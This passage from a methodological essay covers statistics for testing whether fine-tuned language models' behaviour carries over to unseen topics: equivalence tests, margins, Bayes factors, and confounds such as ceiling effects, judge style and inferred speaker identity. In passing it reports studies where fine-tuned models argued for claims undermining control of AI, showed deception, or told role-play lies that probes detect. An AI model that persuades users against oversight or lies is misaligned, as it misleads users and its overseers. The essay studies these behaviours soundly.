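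The hard part is the first step, so they suggest trying a range of assumptions instead of relying on one.

Card and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to published work and found that many experiments were too small. They looked at 117 comparisons in which people rated generated text, taken from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale under typical conditions.

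Small experiments also distort the gaps they do find. One of their examples compares two models on 500 questions, where the true difference is 2 points and the models get the same result on 90% of questions. The test has about a 25% chance of detecting the difference, and when it does, the observed difference is on average 1.9 times the true one. A small held-out-topic test is therefore likely to either miss a modest gap or exaggerate it.

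### The consensus statements again

The intervals that Bakker and colleagues published, which gave the two p-values calculated earlier, also show roughly how large a gap between seen and unseen topics the comparison does not rule out. The calculation treats the seen-topic and unseen-topic results as independent samples, which is reasonable for the participants because the researchers recruited new people for each session.

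| Comparison | Topic gap | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 2 points | −1.5 to 5.5 | 0.27 |
| Best statement against best opinion | 5.5 points | 0.2 to 10.8 | 0.04 |

The first comparison is a null result, but it is fairly informative because it makes a gap much above 5 points unlikely. The second is barely significant, and is compatible with anything from almost no gap to a gap of nearly 11 points.

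Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor way to test for a significant difference. The intervals for the best statements, 61% to 69% and 56% to 63%, overlap, so a reader who looked only at them might conclude that there was no significant difference. According to an article in The Psychologist, the combined width of two separate intervals is usually about 40% greater than the width of the interval for their difference. Here, the half-widths are 4 and 3.5 points, which add up to 7.5, but the half-width for the difference is only √(4² + 3.5²), or 5.3, because chance errors in two independent samples partly cancel.

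Both results are less certain than they look in the table, because the unseen questions came from only 14 topics. The published intervals come from resampling the data, and they are probably too narrow if the resampling didn't keep whole topics together. If allowing for topics doubled the standard error for the unseen questions and left the other unchanged, the interval for the average statements would become about −3.6 to 7.6, and the p-value for the best statements would rise to about 0.18.

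### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test can't establish that a gap is exactly zero, because it could always miss a small enough gap. An equivalence test is used to show the weaker claim that the gap is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where a company may want to show that a cheaper version of a drug reaches the bloodstream in the same amount as the original. Schuirmann (1987), of the US Food and Drug Administration, analysed the now-standard form of the test in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, psychologists took up equivalence tests much later, when they wanted to interpret failed replications.

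The procedure reverses the usual burden of proof. Where m is the margin, it starts from two null hypotheses: that the true gap is m or more, and that it is −m or less. For large samples, the tests are

z(upper) = (observed gap − m) / SE

z(lower) = (observed gap + m) / SE

Researchers can claim equivalence only if z(upper) is below −1.645 and z(lower) is above 1.645, which means both one-sided p-values are below 0.05. Although this takes two tests, the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true gap can't be too large in both directions at once.

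Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m is a simpler way to get the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

With a margin of 6 points, chosen only for illustration, the average statements in Bakker and colleagues' study pass. Their 90% interval runs from about −1 to 5, and the larger of the two p-values is about 0.013. The best statements fail because their interval, about 1 to 10, extends past the margin.

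Failing doesn't show that a gap is larger than the margin. Lakens points out that an equivalence test and an ordinary test together have four possible outcomes. They are all possible with a margin of 6 points:

| Significant gap? | Equivalent? | Example | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Bakker and colleagues' average statements | −1.5 to 5.5 | −1 to 5 |
| Yes | No | Their best statements | 0.2 to 10.8 | 1 to 10 |
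| Yes | Yes | Invented: 3-point gap, standard error 1.2 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 1 to 5 |
| No | No | Invented: 60% against 55%, 300 questions each | −3 to 13 | −1.6 to 11.6 |

In the last row, the data are too weak to support either claim. People who rely on an ordinary test alone would group it with the first row, because both are null results.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, includes a check on whether language models do equally well in both languages. Four models showed a significant difference on a paired test, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

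For most claims about generalisation, the concern is only whether the model does worse on unseen topics. A non-inferiority test therefore drops the lower bound and tests only whether the gap is smaller than m. The result depends on the upper end of the 90% interval, so Bakker and colleagues' average statements would again pass and their best statements would fail. A much higher score on unseen topics would still be worth checking, since those topics may be easier.

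### Why a null result with good power is not enough

Schuirmann showed that an ordinary test can give absurd results as evidence of sameness, even when it is required to have high estimated power. When he wrote, the standard method for comparing drugs was to require a non-significant difference and at least 80% estimated power to detect a gap as large as the margin.

In one of his examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the drugs count as equivalent under the old method. With a standard error of 2, the estimate is three times as precise and the true difference is much more clearly below 20, but the drugs no longer count as equivalent because the difference is now significant. The two one-sided tests give the sensible results, showing equivalence only with the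 smaller standard error.

The old method's error rate is also unpredictable. Its maximum chance of wrongly declaring equivalence was about 6% in a small study and nearly 10% in a larger one, and it approaches 20% as studies get larger.

### How many questions it takes

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which for two rates near r becomes

n on each side = 2r(1 − r) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

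If the true gap is zero and the rate is 70%, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a 6-point margin requires about 1,000 independent questions on each side. A 3-point margin would require about 4,000. With fewer than about 316 on each side, even an exact tie would fail at the 6-point margin, because the 90% interval would be too wide.

A non-inferiority test uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and needs about 720 questions a side. But if the true gap is 2 points, it is only 4 points from the margin, and the test needs about 1,620 questions a side.

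Each of these figures has to be multiplied by the design effect. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, a test with 40 questions per topic needs about 3,500 questions on 88 topics to provide as much information as 720 independent questions. With 4 questions per topic, it needs fewer than 1,000 questions, but about 234 topics.

Much smaller samples can suffice when two models answer the same questions, such as one trained without the held-out topics and one trained with them put back in. The relevant quantity is then d, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

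n = d × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

If the models differ on 10% of questions, showing equivalence within 6 points takes only about 240 questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this approach to check claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. In one comparison of two compressed models on 1,000 maths questions, the scores were 0.58 points apart, but the models differed on 17.7% of the questions. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. That number is probably too low, because the calculation uses 0.84 where Lakens's formula has 1.28. With 2,730 questions, the chance of showing equivalence would be about 60%, and reaching 80% would take nearly 3,800.

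Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None of them stated a margin in advance.

### Choosing a margin

Statistical methods can't determine the margin. Schuirmann left the choice to experts in medicine and pharmacy. For a trained behaviour, the margin depends on how large a loss of that behaviour would matter to the people using the model.

A natural choice for the margin is a share of the training effect. If training raises the score on seen topics by 40 points, and a loss of up to 15% of that gain is acceptable, the margin is 6 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) similarly sets a margin of 5 points for differences within a group of similar models, because the gap between that group and better models was 30 to 48 points.

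A margin set as a fixed number of points can be stricter for one measure than for another. In Bakker and colleagues' study, the average statements led an even split by 28 points on seen topics, so a 6-point margin allows them to lose about a fifth of that lead. The best statements led by only 15 points, so the same margin allows them to lose two fifths, and they still fail the test.

When the untrained model scores differently on the two sets of topics, the margin should apply to the training effects and not to the final scores. To test whether at least a share k of the effect carried over, calculate

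retained = effect on unseen topics − k × effect on seen topics

and check whether the lower end of its 90% interval is above zero. If the two effects are independent estimates, the standard error is √(SE(unseen)² + k² × SE(seen)²). This calculation also allows for the uncertainty in the effect on seen topics, which a margin based on its estimated size would ignore.

Suppose training raised scores by 40 points on seen topics, with a standard error of 3, and by 36 points on unseen topics, with a standard error of 4. An estimated 90% of the effect carried over. For k = 2/3, the lower end of the interval for the unseen gain minus k times the seen gain is about 2, so the data support the claim that at least two thirds of the effect carried over. For k = 3/4, the lower end is about −1.6, so the data don't support the claim that at least three quarters carried over.

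Other studies have based the margin on the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Such a margin is easy to calculate, but a fifth of a standard deviation could be a trivial loss for one behaviour and most of the training effect for another.

If there is no better basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. For researchers limited to 200 independent questions on each side, that margin would be about 13 points. Few people would call a 13-point loss negligible, but stating the figure at least makes it obvious how little the test can show.

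A margin can also be too wide for the claim it is meant to support. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes an equivalence test on three runs of each model with a margin of 5 points, which was also its threshold for saying that a model's preferences mattered. The paper acknowledges that passing the test was compatible with an effect right at that threshold.

### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A factor of 10 in favour of no gap means the data were ten times as likely if there was no gap as under the alternative. Bayes factors can therefore separate evidence for no gap from a lack of evidence either way, which a p-value can't do.

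The alternative has to specify which gaps are plausible. A simple version assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If SE is the standard error of the observed gap, and z is the observed gap divided by SE, the Bayes factor in favour of no gap is

√(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp( −(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²) )

With τ set at 10 points, the Bayes factor for Bakker and colleagues' average statements is about 3.1, which is modest evidence for no gap. For the best statements, the p-value is 0.04, but the Bayes factor is about 0.56, which is only weak evidence for a gap (1.8 to 1).

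Bayes factors also show that a small test can provide only weak evidence of sameness. If 200 questions a side carry only as much information as 41 independent ones, an exact tie in scores gives a Bayes factor of just 1.4 in favour of no difference. If all 200 were independent, a tie would give 2.4.

The main objection is that the answer depends on τ. With τ at 5 points, the factor for the average statements falls from 3.1 to 1.7, because an alternative hypothesis of smaller gaps is harder to tell apart from no gap. A gap of exactly zero is also an odd hypothesis when partial carry-over seems to be normal. Researchers can instead compare gaps inside the margin with gaps outside it, but they still have to say how likely each size of gap was before seeing the data. Lakens regards Bayesian and ordinary tests as answers to different questions and sees no problem with reporting both.

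### Comparing one significant result with one that is not

Researchers sometimes test the training effect separately on seen and unseen topics. If it is significant only on the seen topics, they may conclude that the behaviour failed to carry over. Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

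Suppose training raised the score by 20 points on seen topics and by 12 on unseen topics, each with a standard error of 8. The first effect has a p-value of 0.012 and the second 0.13. But the difference between the two effects is 8 points with a standard error of 11.3, which gives a p-value of 0.48 and a 95% interval from about −14 to 30. That interval is too wide to establish either that the effects differ or that they are similar.

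The opposite mistake is to conclude that a behaviour carried over fully because the effect was significant on both sets. With standard errors of 5 points, effects of 40 points on the trained topics and 15 on the topics left out would both be clearly significant, even though most of the effect was lost. The solution in both cases is to test the difference in training effects directly, as Kirk and colleagues did for their chatbots.

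### Calculating power from the observed result

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call using power calculations to interpret a non-significant result "fundamentally flawed". For example, a researcher might try to check whether a test had enough power by treating the observed gap as the true one and calculating the chance of detecting it.

Calculating a test's power from the observed gap only restates the p-value. For a two-sided z-test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, a p-value of 0.27 gives 20%, and a p-value of 0.50 gives 10%. Every non-significant result therefore seems to come from a weak test, even if the sample was very large.

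Observed power can also mislead people. Someone who trusts a null result more when observed power is higher will put the most trust in results that only just missed significance, which are the null results with the strongest evidence against a zero gap.

Calculating the power to detect a gap chosen on other grounds, like the 13-point figure above, isn't circular in this way. But once the data are in, a confidence interval is more useful because it also reflects the observed gap. A commentary, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), makes much the same point, and accepts the smallest detectable effect as a decent rule of thumb.

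Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey against every use of observed effects in power calculations.

### Replies

One reply is that equivalence tests replace an arbitrary 0.05 threshold with an arbitrary margin. The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five ways of routing text through a language model, in ten pairs. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the model's error measure, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing these results could have reported either one.

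Fixing the margin in advance prevents that, but the chosen margin may not suit every reader. It helps to also report the smallest margin at which the result would have passed, so that a reader who would accept a 10-point loss and one who would accept only 3 can each judge the result. For Bakker and colleagues, this smallest margin is about 5 points for the average statements and 10 for the best ones.

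Another reply is that critics overemphasise statistical power. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current Sample Size Conventions*, argues that there is no sound basis for calling every study with less than 80% power inadequate, and that the focus on power neglects a finished study's estimates and confidence intervals. This seems right, and it supports some null results. If the 95% interval for a topic gap runs from −2 to 2 points, researchers can reasonably say that the behaviour carried over to topics like those tested with little or no loss, whatever power they calculated beforehand. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, themselves recommend using confidence intervals to interpret null results.

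Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, which promotes reviews of medical research, says that a large body of evidence with no detectable difference can justify concluding that a treatment does not work in practice, because any effect must be trivially small. Similarly, if ten teams each found no significant topic gap, readers might treat their agreement as strong evidence of generalisation.

But it matters how the results are combined. Altman and Bland's 1995 note describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant benefit, so a simple count would have suggested that the drugs didn't work. The pooled results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

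The same could happen with topic gaps. Suppose ten experiments each measure the gap with a standard error of 6 points. If the true gap is 5 points, all ten will give null results about a quarter of the time. Pooling the estimates reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, which makes it possible to distinguish two cases that a count of ten null results cannot. If the estimates average 5 points, the pooled 95% interval is about 1.3 to 8.7, which is good evidence of a gap. If they average 0.5 points, the pooled 90% interval is about −2.6 to 3.6, which is good evidence that any gap is smaller than 6 points.

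Pooling requires each team to publish its estimated gap and standard error, even if its results were disappointing. It also requires a common scale, which is a problem when one team measures win rates, another the distance between survey answers, and a third a reviewer's accuracy. One possible scale is the share of the training effect that carried over, though its value depends on how each team measures the effect.

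## What equal scores can mean besides generalisation

Even when strong pooled evidence shows that a trained model scores almost the same on seen and unseen topics, little or nothing may have carried over. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own check.

### Behaviour that was there before training

The model may have behaved this way on the unseen topics before fine-tuning, as in the invented case where both scores were 60% although the training effects were 40 and 20 points. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Emergent Persuasion*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 1,000 arguments for claims on harmless topics. They then had it reply to simulated users who disagreed with a claim, without telling it to persuade anyone, and counted how often it argued for the claim.

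| Type of claim | Before training | After training | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% | +13 points |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% | −1 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | +36 |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 33% | +8 |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | +4 |

The trained model argued for controversial claims about as often as for harmless opinions. Similar scores after training are not enough to conclude that a habit learned on harmless topics spread to controversial ones, because the original model already argued for controversial claims 78% of the time. The habit did spread to conspiracy theories, even though the trained model argued for them less often than for controversial claims.

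Even the figure of −1 could be misleading, because the test counted only arguments in favour of the claim. In Chang and colleagues' examples, the original model tends to present both sides, while the fine-tuned model takes a firm position for or against. A model that began arguing against controversial claims would have changed a great deal without raising its score. So measuring the untrained model helps only if the change would affect the score.

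### Scores near the top or bottom of the scale

Equal scores are weak evidence of generalisation when both are close to a limit. On harmless factual claims, Chang and colleagues' original model already tried to persuade users 91% of the time, so training could add at most 9 percentage points, however well the behaviour carried over.

Easy test questions can hide a topic gap for the same reason. Suppose a model scores 98% on seen topics and 95% on unseen ones, a difference of 0.41 units on the probit scale. If harder questions lowered the seen-topic score to 50%, the same probit difference would put the unseen-topic score at 34%, a gap of 16 points instead of 3.

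A limit on the scale can also make a behaviour seem to carry over less to a closely related topic than to a distant one. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). The credulity score fell by 0.06 on health questions and by 0.27 on questions about hobbies, games and practical skills. But the untrained model scored only 0.10 on health, compared with 0.34 on hobbies, so its health score had far less room to fall. As a share of the starting score, the falls were 60% and 79%, which are much closer.

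Domingues and colleagues divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which makes such figures easier to compare. This mattered especially for deception, which their untrained models already showed between 46% and 70% of the time. But when the starting score is close to 100%, the correction becomes unreliable and harder questions are a better remedy. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% is half of the largest possible gain, but on a test of 100 questions it amounts to one extra success.

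### Training on each topic in turn

Scores may be equal only because the unseen topics are easier. The untrained model's scores are an imperfect guide to difficulty, so a stronger design trains two models, with each topic included in training for one and left out for the other.

Suppose a model scores 60% on topic A when it has trained on that topic and 50% when it hasn't. Topic B is easier, and the model scores 80% on it with training and 70% without.

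| | Score on A | Score on B | Apparent topic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 60% (seen) | 70% (unseen) | −10 points |
| Model trained on B | 50% (unseen) | 80% (seen) | +30 points |

The model trained on A seems to do 10 points better on unseen material, and the model trained on B seems to do 30 points worse. The average of −10 and 30 is 10, which is what each topic really loses when it is left out of training. This works because B's advantage of 20 points counts against the gap in one direction and towards it in the other:

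½ × { [A seen − B unseen] + [B seen − A unseen] } = ½ × { [A seen − A unseen] + [B seen − B unseen] }

The same loss can produce exactly equal scores. If B were only 10 points easier than A, so that models scored 70% on B when it was in training and 60% when it was left out, the model trained on A would score 60% on both topics. A researcher who ran only that half of the experiment would find the two scores equal however many questions they added.

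In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to seven language tasks, each with five or six domains. The question-answering task, for example, has domains for geography, history, philosophy, science, society and technology. They gave every domain within a task the same amount of labelled data so that any of them could be used for training or testing. They measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 models.

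They distinguish two kinds of drop. The "source drop", the usual comparison, compares a model's score on its own training domain with its score on the new one. The "target drop" compares its score on the new domain with the score of a model trained there. In the example above, the source drops are −10 and 30, while the target drop is 10 in both directions. Subtracting the target drop from the source drop gives the difference in difficulty between the two domains, measured by how well a model trained on each domain scores on that domain.

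Calderon and colleagues found real losses in every task, but a large source drop often came from moving to a harder domain. Their "unobserved" scenario is more relevant to equal scores, because the new domain is easier and this hides a loss. In their illustration, a model appears to generalise excellently because it scores 70 on its own domain and 85 on a new one, but a model trained on the new domain would have scored 90.

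With more topics, researchers don't need a separate model for each. They could divide 20 topics into five groups of four and train five models, leaving a different group out each time. Each model would then train on 16 topics, and each topic would be left out for only one model. The gap for a topic is the average score of the four models trained on it minus the score of the model that wasn't, with all five tested on new questions.

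This also allows a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because each topic has its own pair of scores. The five models share most of their training data, so the 20 gaps aren't fully independent and the p-value is only approximate.

Rotating which topics are left out controls for differences in difficulty but not for leakage. If questions about alcohol taxes stay in training whenever sugar taxes are left out, the measured gap will still be too small.

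### Judges that respond to style

When a language model scores the answers, equal scores may show only that the trained model uses the same style on every topic. For example, training might teach a warm, confident tone that the judge model scores highly. That tone would appear in answers on any topic, and may raise the scores on unseen topics even if the intended behaviour is missing there.

Another of Graham and colleagues' food-safety experiments shows how much style can matter. They rewrote the accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, without making them less accurate, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. On new food-safety questions, the model's credulity score rose by 0.47 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.55). Some of that rise is probably tone, because the judge's scale counts wellness-culture language as a sign of credulity. But it isn't all tone, because the model also pushed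 back less firmly when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. Its score for firmness fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

One check is to test without a judge, for instance by making the model choose between two fixed answers. Another is to train a second model on the same style with different content. If both models' scores rise equally, the style could explain the increase by itself. Domingues and colleagues use two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. This guards against biases specific to one judge, but both may favour the same style.

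### Changes that appear everywhere

Fine-tuning can also produce equal scores on seen and unseen topics by changing how the model responds to everything. Jo's model, for example, became less sure of its answers even on general-knowledge questions where public opinion was irrelevant. A negative control can check for this by using a set of items on which the behaviour shouldn't change if the proposed explanation is right.

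Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. These questions have little to do with politics, and the economics training barely changed how left- or right-wing the answers were. On the credulity scale, the same questions moved a lot:

| Training data on food safety | Change on health questions | Change on the hobby questions |
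|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| Accurate answers in a wellness voice | +0.49 | +0.27 |
| Pseudoscience | +0.88 | +0.59 |

The model trained on pseudoscience scored about 0.98 on health and 0.93 on hobbies. These nearly equal scores aren't good evidence that it learned a specific attitude to medicine and carried it to other subjects, because it had become credulous about almost everything and both scores were close to the limit. Its accuracy on school maths problems also fell from 94.6% to 78.4%.

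The results for the wellness voice are harder to interpret. On broader science questions, the score rose by 0.21, less than on hobby questions, so those questions alone show no sign of an effect specific to science. But hobby questions may be a poor control for credulity, even though they may work for other behaviours. A model can answer a question about puzzles in a rigorous or a wellness-magazine voice, and the untrained model's score of 0.34 suggests that the judge rated its ordinary answers as less than fully rigorous.

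General damage to the model needs a separate check. Domingues and colleagues add benign controls trained on the same prompts, and flag any model whose ability on standard tests falls by more than 5 percentage points while its bad behaviour increases. Their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 points, so they warn that part of its apparent change may be a loss of competence. They also score coherence separately and leave incoherent answers out of the main results. This avoids counting nonsense as bad behaviour, but a badly damaged model is then scored only on the answers that still made sense, which are fewer and may be unusual.

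### A political slant that spread from economics

The main experiment of Graham and colleagues combines most of these checks. They wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. They kept all the answers in dry academic prose and used keyword filters and manual review to exclude other topics. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked each copy about ten kinds of subject absent from training.

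An ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 judged each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift is the trained model's average score minus the untrained model's on the same questions, so a negative shift is a move to the right. Some of the results, with 95% intervals:

| Subject | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, new questions | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.15) | +0.26 (0.19 to 0.31) | −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.03) |
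| Criminal justice | −0.32 (−0.42 to −0.22) | +0.20 (0.15 to 0.24) | −0.11 (−0.14 to −0.09) |
| Environment | −0.25 (−0.34 to −0.16) | +0.17 (0.12 to 0.22) | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.08) |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.06) | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.26) | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 (−0.18 to −0.08) | +0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |

Averaged over all ten subjects absent from training, the shifts were −0.20 and +0.19. These are 88% of the shift on economics for the right-leaning data and 75% for the left-leaning data. On a held-out-topic test, this would be strong generalisation, but a company that wanted help with economics questions would be unlikely to want the model's opinions on criminal justice to change as well. The intervals come from resampling the questions, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

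The balanced data moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, by 0.05 on average. The right-leaning shift shrinks to about −0.15 and the left-leaning shift grows to +0.25 when both are measured from the balanced model instead of the untrained one.

In a second comparison, Graham and colleagues tested whether the original model would do the same without fine-tuning if it saw some of the examples in its prompt. They gave it five training questions and answers and told it to keep the same perspective on every topic. On economics, this moved the model almost as far as fine-tuning did. On the ten subjects left out of training, left-leaning examples moved it by about +0.15, roughly three quarters of the effect of fine-tuning, but right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01. Prompting therefore predicted the effect of fine-tuning much better for the left-leaning data than for the right-leaning data.

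The judge could have been reacting to academic prose. A prompt telling the original model to act as a market-minded economist moved its score on economics questions by −0.35, further than fine-tuning on right-leaning answers did. Graham and colleagues thought the prompt changed the tone more than the opinions, so they also had the trained models pick between a left-wing and a right-wing option on 159 questions, with no judge. The model trained on right-leaning answers picked the left-wing option 23% of the time, compared with 60% for the balanced model and 84% for the left-leaning one, and tone can't explain differences that large.

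A test on 1,506 Pew survey questions showed a more modest effect. It measured how much closer a model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The untrained model scored 0.047, compared with 0.008 after right-leaning training and 0.072 after left-leaning training. The slant spread widely but unevenly across subjects. On a 2020 survey about guns, the right- and left-trained models scored −0.03 and +0.21, while on trust in science their scores hardly differed.

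Some of the new opinions were extreme. When the model trained on right-leaning economics was asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", a judge called 28% of its answers extreme (interval 7% to 48%). The judge called none of the answers from the untrained and balanced models extreme. The interval is wide because there were only eight such questions.

The weakest part of the evidence is the repeat on Gemma-3-12B, an open model. Left-leaning data moved it by +0.09 and right-leaning data by −0.04, which Graham and colleagues call consistent but smaller. But the balanced data moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did. On that measure, the shift to the right can't be due to the slant of the answers. In the test with two fixed options, right-leaning data did move Gemma further right than balanced data, as expected.

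### Learning who is speaking

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. Their best evidence comes from training GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about songs and artists, written in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. Its answers on the same ten subjects moved by −0.22 on average, slightly more than after training on 200 answers on right-leaning economics. The music answers contained no economic policy to generalise from, so an inferred identity is a natural explanation.

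Results were more mixed for a model trained to sound like a classical-music snob. It moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08), perhaps because such a person has no obvious politics. The speaker's voice mattered in economics too. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning answers in the usual chatbot style without changing their content, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13.

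This evidence is suggestive but indirect. None of these experiments identified a representation of the speaker inside the model and showed that removing it stops the spread. Shared associations between opinions could produce much the same results.

For other trained behaviours, researchers can look for questions where a skill and an identity would lead to different answers. For example, a model trained to write consensus statements may have learned to find what a group agrees on, or it may have learned to sound like a cautious moderate, which would please many divided groups on almost any topic. Researchers could test it on a group whose members all hold the same radical view. A model with the skill would state that view, while one imitating a moderate would soften it.

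### Topic is only one thing that changes

A behaviour can carry over to every topic in a test and still fail when the wording, task or length of the conversation changes. Earlier work on lie detection shows this. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained classifiers on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading) to tell whether a statement is true. The statements covered six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the home countries of inventors.

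The classifiers were trained on five topics at a time, using both plain statements and statements containing "not", and tested on the sixth. Logistic regression, a standard method, was right 94.6% of the time, and the paper's own method 93.9%. Classifiers trained only on plain statements also worked across topics, but failed on statements containing "not".

Their explanation can be written as a short formula. For each statement,

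activation ≈ topic average + t × G + t × p × P

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. G and P are two directions in the space of activations. Going from false to true therefore moves the activation by 2(G + P) for plain statements and by 2(G − P) for negated ones.

A classifier trained on plain statements learns to look along roughly G + P. How well that separates negated statements depends on

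(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

which is zero if G and P have the same length. The classifier would then do no better than guessing on negated statements. The topic average drops out of the calculation, so testing on more topics could never reveal the problem if all the test statements were plain ones.

Bürger and colleagues' method and logistic regression scored almost the same on unseen topics. The researchers then tested both on lies that the model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer. Their method was right 93.8% of the time, but logistic regression fell to 79%.

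Even role-plays covered only some kinds of conversation. *Truth is Universal* used conversations with the lie at the end. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that classifiers trained on simple statements carried over quite well to short conversations of that kind, but very poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

Those experiments trained classifiers without changing the language model. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit for a fine-tuned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence in their answers. To create the training targets, they asked a model each question many times, measured how often it gave its most common answer, and converted that frequency into a confidence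 that matched its accuracy.

One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Mann–Whitney test compares pairs in the same way, and a score of 0.5 is chance level. On new questions from the training domains, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini raised this measure by 0.17 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.20). Its accuracy hardly changed, so it had become better at judging which of its answers were correct. Both models also improved, though by less, on medicine, law and common misconceptions, which were not in the training data.

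Steyvers and colleagues then changed the task by showing the model two questions and asking which it was more likely to get right. A model that can tell an answer with a 90% chance of being right from one with a 60% chance should find this easy, but training on single questions didn't reliably help with pairs, or vice versa. Training on both tasks brought broader gains. If they had changed only the subject matter, they might have concluded that the models had learned a general ability to judge their own reliability.

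Conversation length can also affect results. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked several models yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths and found effects on truthfulness that single-prompt tests would have missed. They didn't fine-tune the models for this, but a fine-tuned behaviour could also depend on length.

Researchers can hold out these features in the same way as topics. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) used suites of small tests, each checking one requirement, such as that adding "not" to a positive review should make it negative. They left one requirement at a time out of fine-tuning, then a whole class of related requirements, then a whole type of test. Fine-tuning on the rest greatly improved results on the requirements it included, but could worsen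 results on those left out. Mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent this.

It is also worth changing topic and format together. Here is an invented example in which the untrained model scores 20% in every cell:

| | Training format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Seen topics | 60% | 45% |
| Unseen topics | 60% | 30% |

In the training format, the whole 40-point effect carries over to unseen topics. In the new format, the effect is 25 points on seen topics and only 10 on unseen ones. The model can rely on a familiar format or a familiar topic, but shows much less of the behaviour when it has neither. A test that changed only the topic would have shown equal effects on seen and unseen topics.

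### What defenders can say

Researchers can test these rival explanations, since each predicts something measurable. If training raises scores equally on seen and unseen topics, well away from the limits of the scale, and the result holds when the trained and held-out topics are swapped, then earlier behaviour and unequal difficulty are poor explanations. If the result also holds without a judge, and scores on the negative controls don't change, then style and a general change in the model are also unlikely explanations. Transfer is then the most likely explanation, at least for topics like those sampled.

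A system like Bakker and colleagues' uses the same format every time, taking a question and a group's opinions and returning a statement. The topic is one of the main things that changes between uses, so testing on new topics is a sensible priority. The same test covers much less of what could go wrong with a chatbot that people use however they like.

An inferred identity is also compatible with generalisation, since Graham and colleagues' models did carry a slant from economics to other subjects. But the models learned more from the data the researchers chose than a way of answering economics questions, and a score for the intended behaviour alone wouldn't reveal the extra opinions.

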